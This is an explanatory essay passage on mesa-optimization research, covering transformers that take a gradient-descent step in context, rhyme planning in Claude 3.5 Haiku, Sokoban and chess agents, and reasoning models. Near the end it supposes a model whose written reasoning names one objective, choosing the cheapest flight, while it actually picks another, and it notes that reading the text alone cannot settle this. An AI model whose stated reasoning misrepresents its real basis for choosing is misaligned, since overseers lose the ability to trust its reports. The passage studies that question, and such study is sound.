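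For a simple example, take the sequence 1, 2, 4, in which each number is w times the one before. A good value of w makes this error small:

½[(2 − w)² + (4 − 2w)²]

At w = 0, the slope is −10, so one gradient descent step of size s moves w to 10s. With s = 0.1, w is 1 and the prediction for the next number is 4, which is too low. With s = 0.2, w is 2 and the prediction is 8, which is correct. The right step size is 1/(1² + 2²), so it depends on the sequence.

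According to von Oswald and colleagues, the transformer's earlier layers do the equivalent of finding this step size, and the last layer then takes a single step. They compared the trained networks with a hand-coded version of the algorithm. Probes for the algorithm's intermediate quantities also became more accurate from layer to layer.

*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves a related result for a simplified one-layer transformer. If the starting items meet a certain condition, the transformer learns to take one gradient descent step on this kind of error. The resulting algorithm recovers the true distribution only under a stronger condition.

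Both papers use the term "mesa-optimization". Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as a form of search, so the term is defensible. But the network adjusts one estimate instead of comparing several, and the error it reduces is implicit in its arithmetic. When it takes only one step, it is close to the algebraic solver Wentworth described. Taufeeque and colleagues also object that this isn't agentic behaviour. The network predicts sequences and doesn't choose actions to achieve anything.

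### Evidence from language models

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025), from Anthropic, reports evidence of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. Before the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, features for possible final words, such as "rabbit" and "habit", were active. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". It therefore represented a future word, used it to compose the line and had more than one candidate available. The experiment doesn't show how the model chose between the candidates or whether it scored them by an objective. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that such explanations apply only to the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of a network's connections applies to any input.

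| Network | Represents the future | Compares alternatives | Scores them by an objective | Researchers' description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela (chess) | Yes | Not tested | Not tested | Look-ahead |
| DRC (Sokoban), with probes | Yes | Some suggestive examples | Some suggestive examples; one direct test failed | Planning; one group doubted that it searched |
| DRC (Sokoban), from its connections | Yes | Yes, between conflicting routes | Partly | Agentic mesa-optimizer |
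| Transformers on linear sequences | Only the next item | No, adjusts one estimate | Only implicitly | Mesa-optimization |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (rhymes) | Yes | Has several candidates | Not shown | Planning |

The networks that have been explained in the most detail are small. DRC has about 1.3 million parameters, and Leela is about the size of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field, says that a substantial gap remains between explaining a behaviour in GPT-2 Small and explaining planning or deception in the most advanced systems.

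### Reasoning in text

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working in readable text before they answer. They may try one approach, find a mistake and switch to a different approach. Bush and colleagues compare how their Sokoban agent revises its routes to how DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained mainly by reinforcement learning, corrects itself.

Whether such a search is internal depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. A single pass through the network produces only the next word or part of a word. If the system is that single pass, the text is outside it, and the network looks more like a controller, because each word it writes affects what it can write next. If the system includes the text, the options and the comparisons between them are inside it. The second boundary seems more reasonable, because the text carries unfinished plans from one step to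 the next, as the Sokoban agent's memory does. Nobody wrote this search by hand, unlike the tree search in the full Leela engine.

Written reasoning also weakens the argument that search takes computation a network could have used for a better policy. That argument assumes the amount of computation is fixed, but a reasoning model can use more by writing more.

The objective is harder to find than the search. Suppose a model lists three flights and writes that it will choose the cheapest. The user may have supplied that criterion, and the model may actually pick whichever flight comes first. A researcher could change the prices or the order of the flights partway through the text and let the model continue. If the choice changes with the order but not with the prices, the model isn't using the objective it wrote down. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents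 that appear to reason are internally optimizing a goal, and reading the text alone can't settle this.
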